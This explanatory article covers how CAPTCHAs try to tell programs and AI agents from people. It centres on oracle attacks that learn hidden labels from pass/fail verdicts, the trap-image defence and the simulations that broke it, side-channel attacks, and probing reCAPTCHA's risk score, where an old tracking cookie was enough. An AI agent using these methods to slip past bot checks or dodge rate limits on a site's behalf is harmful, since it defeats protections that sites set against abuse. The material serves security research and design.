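# Can CAPTCHAs still tell AI agents from people when the test can be learned from its own verdicts?

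## What a CAPTCHA tests and why sites use one

A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer sets and grades, meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Websites require one before actions that a program could repeat thousands of times, such as opening an account, posting a comment or buying a ticket. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In Alan Turing's original test, a human judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, whereas a CAPTCHA uses a computer as the judge.

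A challenge is one instance of the test, such as a single grid of pictures. A label is the correct answer to an item in the challenge, which the service knows and the visitor does not. The verdict is the result the visitor sees after an attempt, usually pass or fail.

### Origins and definition

In 1996 the computer scientist Moni Naor proposed in *Verification of a human in the loop* that a web service should set the user a problem before processing a request. The problem had to be easy for people, and the best known programs had to fail on "a non-negligible fraction of the instances". This is a modest requirement, since programs can still succeed some of the time. According to Rijo's *Explaining CAPTCHA* (2026), the search engine AltaVista put the idea into practice in 1997 by adding a distorted-text test to the page where anyone could submit a web address for indexing.

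Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford coined the name "CAPTCHA" at Carnegie Mellon University in 2000. Their paper *CAPTCHA* (2003) formally defined it as a test that meets two conditions. At least a share α of the human population must pass with a probability above β, and anyone who has a program that passes with a probability above η must be able to use that program to solve a hard problem in artificial intelligence. A problem is hard if no current program answers a set share of instances correctly within a set time, and AI researchers agree that such a program is difficult to find.

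The second half follows the logic of cryptography. Nobody can prove that no program will ever pass a test that people pass because, as von Ahn and colleagues note, the human brain is itself a program that passes. A designer can prove, however, that anyone who breaks the test has also solved the underlying problem. This is the basis of the paper's "win-win" argument that either the CAPTCHA holds and tells people from programs, or it breaks and AI has advanced. Von Ahn and colleagues already had an example, which they regarded as real progress in text recognition. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had written a program that passed Yahoo's distorted-word test about 80% of the time.

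The argument fails if a program passes because it has obtained the answers, since it then recognises nothing and AI does not advance. The paper's definition of a CAPTCHA therefore rules out any test that relies on a secret database. The code and data must be public, and only the random choices made for each visitor may stay hidden. A picture test that draws on a private stock of labelled photographs falls outside this definition. If its verdicts let a program work out the labels bit by bit, the program can beat the test without any advance in AI.

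### Three forms in use

In the oldest form of CAPTCHA, the visitor reads a picture of warped letters and types them. The service generated the picture from text it already holds, so it grades the answer by comparing two strings, and the visitor learns at once whether they match. Programs could do this as well as people within about a decade. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) note in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* that programs had passed 99% accuracy by 2014. They also had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of ten kinds. For distorted text, they estimated accuracy from how often people who saw the same image agreed, which ranged from 50% to 84% depending on the distortion. Much of the disagreement was over capital letters. When capitalization was ignored, agreement ranged from 73% to 93%, still below the programs' accuracy.

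Google bought the reCAPTCHA service in 2009, moved it from text to photographs in 2012 and released reCAPTCHA v2 in 2014 (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023, *Dazed & Confused*). In v2, the visitor ticks a box marked "I'm not a robot". If background signals leave doubt, a grid of pictures appears, and the visitor clicks every one that shows a named object. Other services ask the visitor to slide a puzzle piece into a gap or turn an object the right way up. The service compares the clicks with its labels for the pictures, and a slider test also checks the timing and accuracy of the drag. The verdict is a pass, a fail or a further round. People typically take 15 to 26 seconds to complete reCAPTCHA's picture tests and 18 to 32 seconds to complete those of its competitor hCaptcha.

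The third form, the invisible check, usually shows no puzzle. Google's version is reCAPTCHA v3, and *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (Liu, 2018) presented it as a way to stop interrupting users altogether. While the visitor uses the site, a script in the page gathers signals, which according to Rijo include cursor paths, scrolling, typing rhythm, the browser and device, the reputation of the network address and any Google cookies. The browser receives a token and passes it to the site's server, which sends it to Google and gets back a risk score.

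Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* documentation defines a score of 1.0 as very likely a good interaction and 0.0 as very likely a bot. It suggests a threshold of 0.5, but each site may set its own. The scale has only eleven levels, and sites that have not added a billing account see four of them, according to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*.

An invisible check never shows the visitor its score. The visitor can observe only the site's reaction, perhaps a request to confirm an email address or a comment quietly sent to a moderator. Google advises sites to act behind the scenes in this way instead of blocking. The score is also not based on a hard AI problem, so the win-win argument does not apply when such a check fails.

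Invisible checks are now the most common kind. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, inspected the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites and found one of four major CAPTCHA services on 35,786 of them. reCAPTCHA v3 accounted for 67% of those, reCAPTCHA v2 for 25%, Cloudflare's mostly invisible Turnstile for 5% and hCaptcha for 3%. The true number is higher, because CAPTCHAs tend to be on sign-up and login pages, which the crawl did not visit. Google has since moved both versions of reCAPTCHA into a product named Google Cloud Fraud Defense, but the verification steps are the same.

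### Bots, agents and solver services

A scripted bot is a program that follows steps fixed in advance. In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Neither program needed to understand the page, so a single unfamiliar question would probably have stopped both.

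An AI web agent uses a general AI model to read web pages and choose what to click and type to reach a goal. OpenAI's early Computer-Using Agent worked from the pixels on the screen, moved a virtual mouse and corrected its errors as it went, as the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 explains in *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026). 爱范儿 wrote the article after GPT-6 completed all 48 levels of a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs, including one that asks for a perfect circle and one that involves parking a car. Agents perform unevenly, though. In the same month, Schneier (2026) relayed an account in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* of a powerful Claude model that went back and forth over which shape was the odd one out until the challenge expired.

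A solver service is a business that returns passed CAPTCHAs for a fee, using people, software or both. For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied this market as customers and as hired workers, and found retail prices as low as $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs. The owner of one such business told them he had tried software, but it stopped working too quickly because sites changed their tests, so he relied on paid people. A pass then correctly shows that a human solved the CAPTCHA, even though the request comes from a program.

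### Two ways to be wrong

A check can wrongly admit a program or wrongly reject a person. For any one test, reducing the first error tends to increase the second. For example, if a site that uses a risk score raises its threshold for passing from 0.5 to 0.7, it turns away every visitor who scores in between, including some people with unusual browsers or habits.

Making puzzles harder involves the same trade-off. When Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues switched hCaptcha from its easy to its difficult setting, human accuracy fell from 81.4% to 70.6%. On reCAPTCHA's pictures, the setting made almost no difference. The researchers ran no programs against either setting, so the study doesn't show how much a site gains from the harder one. 爱范儿 compares the problem to designing a bear-proof rubbish bin, which has to defeat the cleverest bear and still open for the least able person. Some people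 are at a disadvantage at any setting, such as colour-blind visitors facing a test that depends on colour.

A site can reject fewer people and admit fewer programs by giving each visitor several challenges. Suppose a person passes a challenge 90% of the time and a program 10%. Requiring two passes in a row cuts the program's success rate to 1%, but also cuts the person's to 81%. Requiring two passes out of three works better, letting the person through about 97% of the time and the program about 3%. Von Ahn and colleagues proved that repetition can widen any positive gap between people and programs as far as a designer likes. The number of rounds in their general bound grows with 1/(β − η)², where β and η are the human and program pass rates. Shrinking the gap from 80 percentage points to 10 therefore raises the bound 64-fold, to more rounds than real visitors would sit through. Once programs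 pass more often than people, repetition favours the programs.

### Raising the cost and telling people apart

Sites use CAPTCHAs mostly to reduce abuse, such as fake accounts, fake reviews, fraud and the copying of their content. One large category of abuse is credential stuffing, in which programs try stolen passwords on many sites. Ousat and colleagues cite the internet company Akamai's count of 193 billion such attempts in 2024.

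Automated traffic can be legitimate. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that programs made 57.5% of the webpage requests Cloudflare saw in mid-2026. Some of those programs index pages for search engines or run errands for paying customers. Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether a low reCAPTCHA score indicates automation or fraud. One page describes a score of 0.0 as "very likely a bot", while another describes it as an interaction that "might be fraudulent". A shopping agent acting with its owner's permission is a bot but isn't committing fraud.

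A check can reduce abuse by making each attempt more expensive, or by telling people from machines and letting only people through. Proof-of-work, which *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes alongside CAPTCHAs as a way to control admission, does only the first. The visitor's computer must complete a calculation that takes much more computing to perform than to verify. This costs almost nothing for one visit but adds up to real money over a million. A person's laptop and a bot's server can both complete the calculation, so the result doesn't show which one is visiting.

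CAPTCHAs were meant to separate people from programs, but Motoyama and colleagues argued that they are better understood as a cost to attackers. At $1 per thousand, passing a CAPTCHA costs a tenth of a cent. That makes spam unprofitable for a spammer who earns less than that per account, but it hardly matters to someone reselling concert tickets. The owner of a solving service they interviewed preferred human workers to software because of cost. If a solving program costs $10,000 to write and human labour costs $0.50 per thousand, the program must deliver 20 million correct answers before it pays for itself, and the site may change its test long before then.

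CAPTCHAs also take up legitimate visitors' time. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA over some 512 billion sessions, or just under six seconds per session. The total assumes that use stayed at its 2010 level of 100 million people a day, so it is rough. They conclude that reCAPTCHA v2 offers no real security and should be retired, citing published attacks in which programs passed about 71% to 100% of the time. These attacks are strong evidence against the claim that the test separates people from machines. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it deters some abuse by making it more expensive, which would have to be tested with data on what attackers spend and earn.

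Sites often have both aims. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) proposes new puzzles against AI agents, with the goals of admitting only human users and giving agents puzzles they "have trouble solving economically". A site with little to steal may need only the second. A site that has to know whether a person is present, say for a vote, needs the first, and whether it succeeds depends on what the check examines. The check may examine an ability, a way of behaving, or a browser and account. It may also ask for a personhood credential, a digital token whose issuer vouches that the holder is a person. Can any of these still tell AI agents from people if a program can learn to pass from the verdicts on its own attempts? And does a capable agent need those verdicts at all?

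## What a pass or a fail reveals about the answers

An oracle attack on a CAPTCHA is an attempt to learn its hidden labels or grading rule from the verdicts on many submitted answers. In computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers questions correctly without showing how. A CAPTCHA service acts as an oracle whenever it grades an answer.

A program is using the service as an oracle only if the verdicts it has seen help it pass more often. *All About Uncertainties and Traps* (Hernández-Castro, Li and R-Moreno, 2020) explains that such an attack can start with a program that sorts pictures very poorly, or even guesses at random, as long as it occasionally passes. Each pass gives the program a set of correctly labelled pictures to learn from, so it passes more often and collects labels faster.

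### One verdict on 22 pictures

Suppose a challenge shows a visitor 22 pictures and asks them to select every picture of Bill Gates. Kwon and Cha (2016), in *A Paradigm Shift for the CAPTCHA Race*, used this task to test a scheme meant to stop programs from learning. Without the scheme's protections, the visitor passes only if all 22 choices are right, so a pass confirms that the selected pictures show Gates and the rest do not.

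A fail shows only that at least one choice was wrong. The visitor can select or leave each of the 22 pictures, which makes 2²², or about 4.2 million, possible answers, and a fail rules out one of them. If a program labels 80% of pictures correctly, a fail lowers the chance that it was right about any given picture in that challenge from 80% to 79.9%. A fail reveals more when fewer answers are possible. If the program already knows 21 of the 22 labels, only two answers remain, so it can work out the last label from either a pass or a fail.

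If mistakes on different pictures are independent, the pass rate is the accuracy per picture raised to the power of 22:

| Accuracy per picture | Pass rate | Average attempts per pass | Average information per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin flips) | 1 in 4.2 million | 4.2 million | under 0.00001 bits |
| 80% | 0.7% | 136 | 0.06 bits |
| 95% | 32% | 3.1 | 0.91 bits |
| 99% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.72 bits |

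Small gains in accuracy on each picture therefore raise the pass rate sharply. A program that improves from 80% to 95% passes 44 times as often. The same arithmetic limits how many pictures a site can show, because a person who gets 99% of pictures right still fails one challenge in five.

The last column shows how much a verdict reduces the program's uncertainty on average. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a pass rate p, the average is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is at most one bit. At a pass rate of 0.7% it is only 0.06 bits, because a failure was already almost certain.

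So little information can confirm 22 labels at once because the program proposed the labels itself. The average also combines about 135 fails, each carrying almost no information, with one pass that carries about 7 bits. If attempts take almost no resources, the program can keep trying until it passes.

How quickly the program improves depends on how it uses the labels it has confirmed. Suppose the service draws from a fixed pool of pictures, and the program guesses afresh each time it sees one, with 80% accuracy. Once it knows the labels for half the pictures, its average accuracy is 90% and its pass rate is about 10%. Once it knows three-quarters, its pass rate is 32%. A program that always gives the same answer to the same picture benefits less from remembering labels, since a pass only confirms what it would have answered anyway. But it can still train on the confirmed pictures to get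 better at judging others.

### Passing without learning from verdicts

Programs have beaten picture CAPTCHAs in several ways without an oracle. The most direct is to recognise what the pictures show. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) describes a Microsoft CAPTCHA that asks visitors to pick out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs. People passed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. The team's test program, which compared colours, sorted 56.9% of the pictures correctly. *Side-channel attack on labeling CAPTCHAs* (Hernandez-Castro, Ribagorda and Saez, 2009) reports that the Asirra team thought it would be hard to exceed 60% without a significant advance in machine vision. A program that sorted 60% of pictures correctly would pass about 0.2% of challenges.

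A year later, *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008) reported a program that classified 82.7% of pictures correctly and passed 10.3% of challenges. Golle had collected 13,000 Asirra pictures, sorted them into cats and dogs, and trained the program on their colours and textures. The labels came from that sorting, so the program learned nothing from the CAPTCHA's verdicts. Its success fits von Ahn and colleagues' win-win argument, because breaking the CAPTCHA also improved image recognition, at least for cats and dogs.

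Recognition has since improved far beyond this. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) says that newer vision models, trained on very large datasets, have closed the gap with people. *Perceptual Gaps* calls it "inevitable" that AI models can learn any task that people can label at scale. Verdicts provide labels more slowly than people do. The 80% program needs an average of 136 attempts to confirm 22 labels, while a person working at the pace of Asirra's users could label 22 pictures in about a minute.

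A program may also exploit statistical quirks in the picture files without recognising what the pictures show. HumanAuth was a CAPTCHA that asked visitors to select the three natural objects, such as a bird or a river, from nine pictures. Its software came with only 113 pictures. In *Side-Channel Attack on the HumanAuth CAPTCHA* (2010), Hernandez-Castro, Ribagorda and Saez measured only properties of the files, such as their size and how far they could be compressed. These measurements were enough to sort 77.9% of the pictures correctly, while always answering "not natural" would have been right for 60.2%. The researchers call this a side-channel attack because it solves the CAPTCHA without solving the AI problem behind it.

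The same researchers had already found that file size alone was enough to tell Asirra's cats from its dogs 57.8% of the time, slightly better than the Microsoft team's colour program. That is a small improvement on guessing for one picture, but over 12 pictures it raises the chance of passing from 1 in 4,096 to about 1 in 720.

HumanAuth's developers had tried to disguise repeated pictures by adding a faint logo at a random position. The researchers made 20,000 such copies from the original pictures and sorted up to 92.7% of them correctly. This figure is the accuracy per picture, although they describe it as bypassing the challenge more than 92% of the time. If a challenge has nine pictures and mistakes are independent, the pass rate would be about 50%, which is still far too high for a working CAPTCHA. The improvement came from repetition, since the training and test copies were made from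 the same originals. The labels came with the software, so this wasn't an oracle attack either.

Finally, a program can hand the challenge to a person, a service that solver companies sell. *Making Defeating CAPTCHAs Harder for Bots* (2017) distinguishes this from solving the puzzle with software and from exploiting a flaw in how a site installed it. The person needs no earlier verdicts and does just as well on pictures no one has seen before, so new pictures give no protection. Limits on failed attempts give little, because the person usually passes.

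### When leakage adds up

A learner can use verdicts to mount a successful oracle attack only if four conditions hold: the verdict depends on hidden labels or a hidden rule, the same items or rules recur, each attempt takes few resources, and the learner keeps what it learns. A designer can weaken each condition, but this usually makes the test somewhat worse for human visitors.

Hernández-Castro, Li and R-Moreno argue that a site can't avoid revealing whether an answer passed, since visitors will find out whether they got in. A site can reveal less, for example by giving a single verdict on two 22-picture challenges. A program that is right on 80% of pictures would then need about 18,000 attempts per pass instead of 136. But a person who is right on 99% of pictures would pass only 64% of the time instead of 80%, and someone who failed wouldn't know which challenge they got wrong. A site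 can also delay the verdict. This may be acceptable for a blog comment waiting for a moderator, but a person buying a ticket needs to know right away whether to try again.

Kwon and Cha made verdicts harder to interpret by leaving random pictures out of the grading. In the stricter version of their scheme, people passed only 64.5% of the time, according to Vice's *Building a Better CAPTCHA by Faking Out Robots*.

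Asirra's designers had proposed giving partial credit for nearly correct answers, but Golle found that this weakened the test considerably and advised against it. In a simplified example where the service forgives one mistake in 12 pictures, a program with Golle's accuracy would pass about 36% of the time instead of 10%. Each pass would reveal less about the correct labels, because 13 sets of labels would fit it, but passes would come more than three times as often. People would gain almost nothing, since they already passed 99.6% of the time.

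Distorted-text tests can avoid repeating items more easily than some other tests, because a public program turns a random number into a new picture each time. A label confirmed by one verdict is therefore of no use for the next challenge. However, anyone can run the same program to produce unlimited labelled examples, so a learner doesn't need the verdicts.

Photographs need someone to label them. Asirra used more than three million from Petfinder, a pet adoption site where animal-shelter volunteers had already recorded which animals were cats and which were dogs. The site added nearly 10,000 more a day. Golle found only six duplicates among the 13,000 pictures collected, so memorising individual pictures would have been almost useless. But the two categories never changed, so a program that learned to tell cats from dogs could also classify new pictures.

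Few sites have such a supply of reliably labelled photographs. If a site labels new pictures carelessly, it will reject people who answer correctly. It could change the task as well as the pictures, but visitors would then have to work out an unfamiliar puzzle. According to W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2019), a draft from the organisation that develops web standards, interactive tests already exclude many people with disabilities. Efforts to include them can create more recurring items. HumanAuth gave each picture a written description for people with impaired vision, but its logo disguised only the picture, and the description stayed the same every time.

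In the patent application *Counteracting Random Guess Attacks Against Human Interactive Proofs with Token Buckets*, Elson, Howell and Douceur (2009) proposed giving each network address and each browsing session a limited allowance of attempts. Every answer uses some of the allowance, and a correct one restores part of it. Once the allowance runs out, the service rejects even a correct answer, and the visitor must give another correct one within, say, five attempts. By their calculation, this cuts the success rate of random guessing on 12 pictures from 1 in 4,096 to about 1 in 3.4 million. It also makes the verdict less informative, because a rejected answer may be correct.

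The limit is much less effective against a program that can recognise the pictures. After one correct answer, a program with Golle's 10.3% pass rate has about a 42% chance of giving another within five attempts. An attacker can also spread the attempts over many computers, each with its own allowance. People in an office may share one network address, so one person's failures use up the allowance for everyone, and anyone who then answers correctly will still see a fail.

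A site can't control whether a learner keeps what it learns, but it can make that knowledge out of date. Hernández-Castro, Li and R-Moreno recommend frequent, major changes to how a service generates its challenges, so that any attack works only for a limited time. They think Google's reCAPTCHA follows this approach but doesn't change often enough. They acknowledge that their recommendations could make CAPTCHAs harder to use.

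Changing the pool of pictures can leak information. Hernández-Castro, Li and R-Moreno discuss a CAPTCHA in which visitors turn pictures the right way up. The service removes pictures that computers have learned to orient and those that people find too difficult. Someone who notices which pictures have disappeared can learn something about them without submitting an answer.

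## Uncertain grading and trap images: a defence against learning and how it failed

If a picture CAPTCHA grades every picture, a pass confirms that all of a program's labels were right. Shinil Kwon and Sungdeok Cha of Korea University tried to remove that certainty in *A Paradigm Shift for the CAPTCHA Race*, the 2016 article that used the Bill Gates task. Under their scheme, a program that passed by luck would store some wrong labels and later fail because of them. Other researchers then found that the mechanism for catching such programs also reveals which of their labels are wrong.

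### How the scheme works

Kwon and Cha took 12,388 pictures from the internet and checked them by hand. Bill Gates appeared in 4,033 of them. Each challenge shows 22 pictures, including at least one with Gates and one without him. The service picks a random number from 0 to 8 and leaves that many pictures ungraded, and the visitor has to be right about all the others to pass. The visitor can't see which pictures are ungraded, and the selection changes with every challenge, so two people can give different answers to the same 22 pictures and both pass.

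If a visitor wrongly selects a picture of somebody else but passes because the service happened to leave that picture ungraded, the service records it as a "trap" for that visitor. Every later challenge it shows them includes one or two of their traps, which it always grades. A program that stored the wrong answer as correct will repeat it and fail, while a person who misclicked should get the picture right the second time.

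The service needs to recognise returning visitors for this to work. Kwon and Cha suggested using their network addresses and behaviour.

### Why Kwon and Cha expected learning to stop

They argued that when the correct answers never change, programs "gather invaluable information from accidental successes". If some pictures are ungraded, a program can't tell which of its 22 answers led to the pass. It will store some wrong answers as correct, and the trap images will then make it fail.

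Their experiments seemed to support this. With ungraded pictures but no traps, their test programs passed only 2.3% of 2,250,000 attempts, as Vice reported. With traps, the rate fell to almost zero. About 19.9% of the labels the programs had stored were wrong.

If mistakes on different pictures are independent, a program that gets 80.1% of pictures right would pass about 2.2% of such challenges, close to the observed 2.3%. Over 2.25 million attempts, that still gave the programs about 52,000 passes, which is a lot of evidence to learn from. They probably failed to improve because they treated each pass as proof that all 22 answers were correct.

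A program could instead treat a pass as strong evidence that its answers were right. If it classifies 80% of pictures correctly, a pass under uncertain grading raises the chance that any one of its answers was right to about 95%, compared with 100% under full grading. Hernández-Castro, R-Moreno and colleagues (2018), in *An oracle-based attack on CAPTCHAs protected against oracle attacks*, made the general point that correct answers still correlate with passing, so a program can still learn. They didn't test an attack based on this. They also noted that uncertain grading weakens the CAPTCHA. The same program would pass about 2% of the time, up from 0.7% under full grading.

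The traps also lowered people's pass rate, from 79.3% to 64.5%. If people's mistakes had been random, a repeated picture would have been no harder than any other, and the pass rate should hardly have changed. The drop suggests that people also repeat some of their mistakes, perhaps on blurred photographs or on men who look like Bill Gates.

### How a trap gives away its label

A visitor's traps appear far more often than other pictures, as Hernández-Castro and colleagues calculated in their 2020 paper. Each challenge shows 22 of the 12,388 pictures, so an ordinary picture appears in about 0.18% of challenges. The service leaves at most eight pictures ungraded, so a visitor's first pass can create at most eight traps. Later challenges include one or two traps, 1.5 on average, so each trap appears in at least 1.5/8 of those challenges, or about 19%.

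That is more than 100 times as often as an ordinary picture. Over 100 challenges, a trap would appear about 19 times, while a given ordinary picture would probably not appear at all. The difference is larger with fewer than eight traps, and a visitor with only one trap would see it in every challenge. Further passes could add more traps and make each one less frequent, but the traps are meant to prevent further passes.

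A program that recognises a trap can also work out its label. A picture becomes a trap only if the visitor answered it wrongly, and there are only two possible answers, so the other answer must be correct. Each returning trap therefore gives a program a chance to correct its mistake, although Kwon and Cha had written that their programs "never had opportunities to correct their misunderstanding".

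It is hard to keep traps from appearing more often than other pictures. The service has to learn the traps from each visitor's mistakes, so each visitor has only a few at first. The full set of pictures has to be large, or someone could label them all. With Kwon and Cha's settings, traps would appear as rarely as other pictures only if a visitor had about 845 of them.

Matching the frequencies of single pictures might not be enough either, because certain pairs or larger groups could still appear together too often. According to Hernández-Castro and colleagues, other researchers used differences in how often pairs appeared to break Foxtail, a password system designed to be safe even when someone is watching.

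### What the simulations showed

The preprint tested a simulation of Kwon and Cha's CAPTCHA instead of the online version. Loading the pictures for one challenge took at least a few seconds, so Hernández-Castro and colleagues judged that thousands of live attempts would take too long. In their provisional results, a program that initially passed 1.4% of challenges passed 100% after attempting about 70,000.

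In the 2020 paper, the researchers simulated two versions of the attack, both starting with a program that classified about 80% of pictures correctly. Both versions eventually passed every challenge. The published runs cover up to 200,000 challenges for the faster version and up to one million for the more cautious one. The researchers say tuning could reduce the number needed.

The simulations are good evidence that the published design leaks labels. They are weaker evidence of how quickly a live service would leak them, because the researchers had to fill gaps in the design's description. The researchers assumed that the service starts using traps as soon as it has one, and that it drops a trap once the visitor answers it correctly. They argue that the attack would still work without the second assumption, but more slowly.

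The 100% pass rate also depends on the pictures staying the same. A program that labels about 80% of the 12,388 pictures correctly has about 2,480 labels to correct. In the preprint, the program stored each correction and otherwise answered as before, so it got no better at recognising Bill Gates in new pictures. If the service replaced half its pictures after such a program had corrected all its labels, the program would label about 90% of the pictures correctly and pass about 16% of challenges, before counting any failures on new traps.

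An attacker might not need the verdicts at all, since Kwon and Cha's whole collection has fewer pictures than Golle sorted from Asirra.

### If the site limits attempts

Hernández-Castro and colleagues assumed that an attacker could make as many attempts as necessary. They imagined a botnet of millions of hijacked computers under one person's control. Each computer could stay under a site's limit on attempts while the total ran into the millions.

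A real service would notice 70,000 attempts from one address. If it limited each address to 100 attempts a day, an attacker would need 700 days with one address or one day with 700 addresses. A limit therefore makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

A strict limit on attempts per address would help more than this suggests, because each visitor has its own traps. The 80% program needs an average of about 47 attempts to pass for the first time, and until then it has no traps to learn from. If each address were limited to ten attempts, about four in five would never pass. The published simulations don't show how many addresses an attack would need under such a limit.

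*Making Defeating CAPTCHAs Harder for Bots* recommends blocking unusually active addresses, but only temporarily, because an address may later pass to someone else. A site could instead give them more or harder puzzles.

The same paper suggests recognising a device by details of its browser, because a bot usually runs on one or a few servers. This would help against a small operator, but much less against the botnet that Hernández-Castro and colleagues had in mind.

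At least one large service had few such defences. *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* (2021) describes a program that passed more than 95% of 270 live challenges, and reports that hCaptcha had "minimal to no mechanism" against automated abuse apart from the puzzle itself. This partly supports the assumption of unlimited attempts, although 270 is far fewer than 70,000. For Asirra, Golle found that limiting visitors' attempts reduced the damage from the attack enough to keep the test practical.

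A site can also require proof-of-work, a calculation that the visitor's browser must finish before every attempt. *NGCaptcha* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that sends no pictures until the calculation is done. This takes one or two seconds, so 70,000 attempts would take a single computer between 19 and 39 hours. That is a small obstacle for anyone willing to make so many attempts, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a large botnet could handle the extra computation.

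Their prototype then shows six pictures, of which two or three are correct. That leaves 35 possible answers, so one fail rules out nearly 3% of them, a far larger share than with 22 pictures. Ding and colleagues warn that their test would be weaker if its set of challenges were small or never changed.

### Repairs that leak or weaken the test

Hernández-Castro and colleagues considered ways to save Kwon and Cha's scheme and found a problem with each.

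The service could hide the traps among decoys, which are ordinary pictures that it repeats just as often. A program would notice a group of frequent pictures but wouldn't know which of them it had answered wrongly. But the verdicts would still depend on which pictures were traps, and a trap would stop appearing once the program got it right. The program would eventually be able to use these clues to tell the traps from the decoys, though it would probably pass less often until then.

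Another option is to collect many traps before using any, so that each one appears no more often than an ordinary picture. This would require the 845 or so traps mentioned earlier, nearly 7% of all the pictures. To collect that many from a program that labels 80% of pictures correctly and repeats its mistakes, the site would have to let it in roughly 950 times, over about 45,000 attempts. Until then the program would face no traps and could keep learning from its passes.

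The service could instead show more traps in each challenge and grade only some of them. A program would then need several passes involving the same trap to work out its label. But the traps would still stand out while there were few of them, and if the service removed a trap after a correct answer, its disappearance would confirm the label. If the service kept its traps, a program's pass rate would rise sharply once it had learned some of their labels, because traps appear more often than other pictures.

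Finally, the service could drop the separate set of traps and show each program more of the pictures it tends to get wrong. This has the same flaw, because the pictures that keep returning are the ones whose answers the program needs to correct. The researchers concluded that the service reveals more about a program's mistakes the more effectively it targets them.

### Is there a theoretical barrier?

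These failures led Hernández-Castro and colleagues to ask whether the scheme faces a theoretical barrier. A defence has to make a program fail where it would otherwise have passed, and the program always finds out whether it passed. They reason that the program can therefore detect the defence and learn from its failures. They offer this as an open question and don't prove it.

The argument makes it plausible that such a defence always leaks some information. A useful proof would also have to show that it leaks enough to matter within a realistic number of attempts. Learning from verdicts alone can be slow. A program that is right about 80% of pictures has about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each label, or roughly 9,000 bits for the whole collection. Since a verdict carries at most one bit, the program would need at least 9,000 verdicts to learn every label, and many more while most verdicts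 were fails.

Kwon and Cha's traps gave the program a second source of information besides the verdicts, because its mistakes affected which pictures it saw. A service that chose pictures without regard to earlier answers would avoid that leak, but its verdicts would still reveal labels unless nothing a program learned from one challenge helped with the next.

Hernández Castro is more hopeful about the long run in the doctoral thesis *Where do captchas fail*. The thesis reports that every CAPTCHA scheme studied by then had failed, but compares them to the first ciphers, which improved as people found ways to break them. The comparison is limited because a cipher's key can be long and random, whereas the labels in a CAPTCHA have to be the answers an ordinary person would give. A program that has learned how people label pictures therefore starts well ahead of random guessing.

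### A principle for later designs

Hernández-Castro and colleagues propose that designers check everything a visitor can observe for statistical differences that might reveal the labels. This includes how often items appear, which ones appear together, and features such as colour and texture.

The researchers apply the idea to Cortcha, a CAPTCHA in which the visitor chooses the missing piece of a photograph and puts it back. In one published example, the missing piece is a flower that looks more like the other flowers in the photograph than the wrong options do. A program could use that resemblance to guess, then learn from the verdicts how the service chooses the wrong options. They think audio CAPTCHAs have a similar weakness if a program can learn how the service adds background noise.

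Contrary to Kwon and Cha's approach, they advise against tailoring challenges to a suspected bot, because this helps the bot adapt and because the bot can easily escape recognition by changing its address or behaviour. Most of their other guidelines concern the supply of pictures, which should be very large, secret and constantly changing. A service should never reuse a picture, and should check whether similar pictures online would help someone infer the labels. It can also mix different kinds of task in one challenge, so that a program can't solve them one at a time.

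The researchers add that a service that changes quickly can relax these rules, because each version only has to resist attack until the next one replaces it. If the pictures were kept secret, the test would also no longer meet von Ahn and colleagues' definition of a CAPTCHA.

Automatically generating new puzzles satisfies several of the guidelines. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* uses scripts to produce 25 of its 27 kinds of puzzle. The rules that create a puzzle also determine its answer, so nobody has to label it. According to the paper, this makes memorising old puzzles less useful. But each kind of puzzle keeps the same rule, so a program might still learn the rule from many examples, as Golle's did with Asirra. The paper suggests limiting the number of attempts to reduce whatever success programs still have.

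Hernández-Castro and colleagues also suggest moving away from hard AI problems altogether. A site could ask for a physical action, such as placing a phone in a particular position, or use a risk score like reCAPTCHA v3's. The score doesn't depend on labelled pictures, but they think an attacker might still learn how the service calculates it and change their program's behaviour to pass.

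## Learning from a risk score

A risk score rates the visitor, so a program has no correct answer to save from one visit and submit on the next. It can still use the score to adjust its behavior. If it changes how it scrolls and its score rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the change probably helped. If the score falls, the program can undo the change and try another. It can do this without access to the service's method for calculating the score.

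Introducing new test material protects a risk score less than it protects a picture test. A service can retire a photograph after one use, but it applies the same scoring rule to everyone until it changes the rule. Any new rule also has to accept ordinary human behavior, so part of what an agent must imitate stays the same.

### Puzzle or no puzzle

In the early version of reCAPTCHA v2, trusted visitors passed as soon as they ticked the box. Others got a grid of pictures, and some of the most suspicious got heavily distorted text. The website learned only whether a visitor had passed, but visitors could also tell roughly how suspicious Google found them from the test they were given.

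Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis (2016), in *I Am Robot*, used this to study what the risk analysis responded to. They changed one feature of a visit at a time, such as the network, the browsing history or the way the pointer moved, and recorded which test they were given. In this part of the study, the researchers drew their conclusions from these controlled experiments themselves, without machine learning.

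The risk score depended most on the age of a Google tracking cookie, a small file that lets Google recognise a returning browser. An old enough cookie worked even if nobody had browsed with it. Browsing history and pointer movement made no difference, even when the movement was erratic. Newly created Google accounts did worse than no account.

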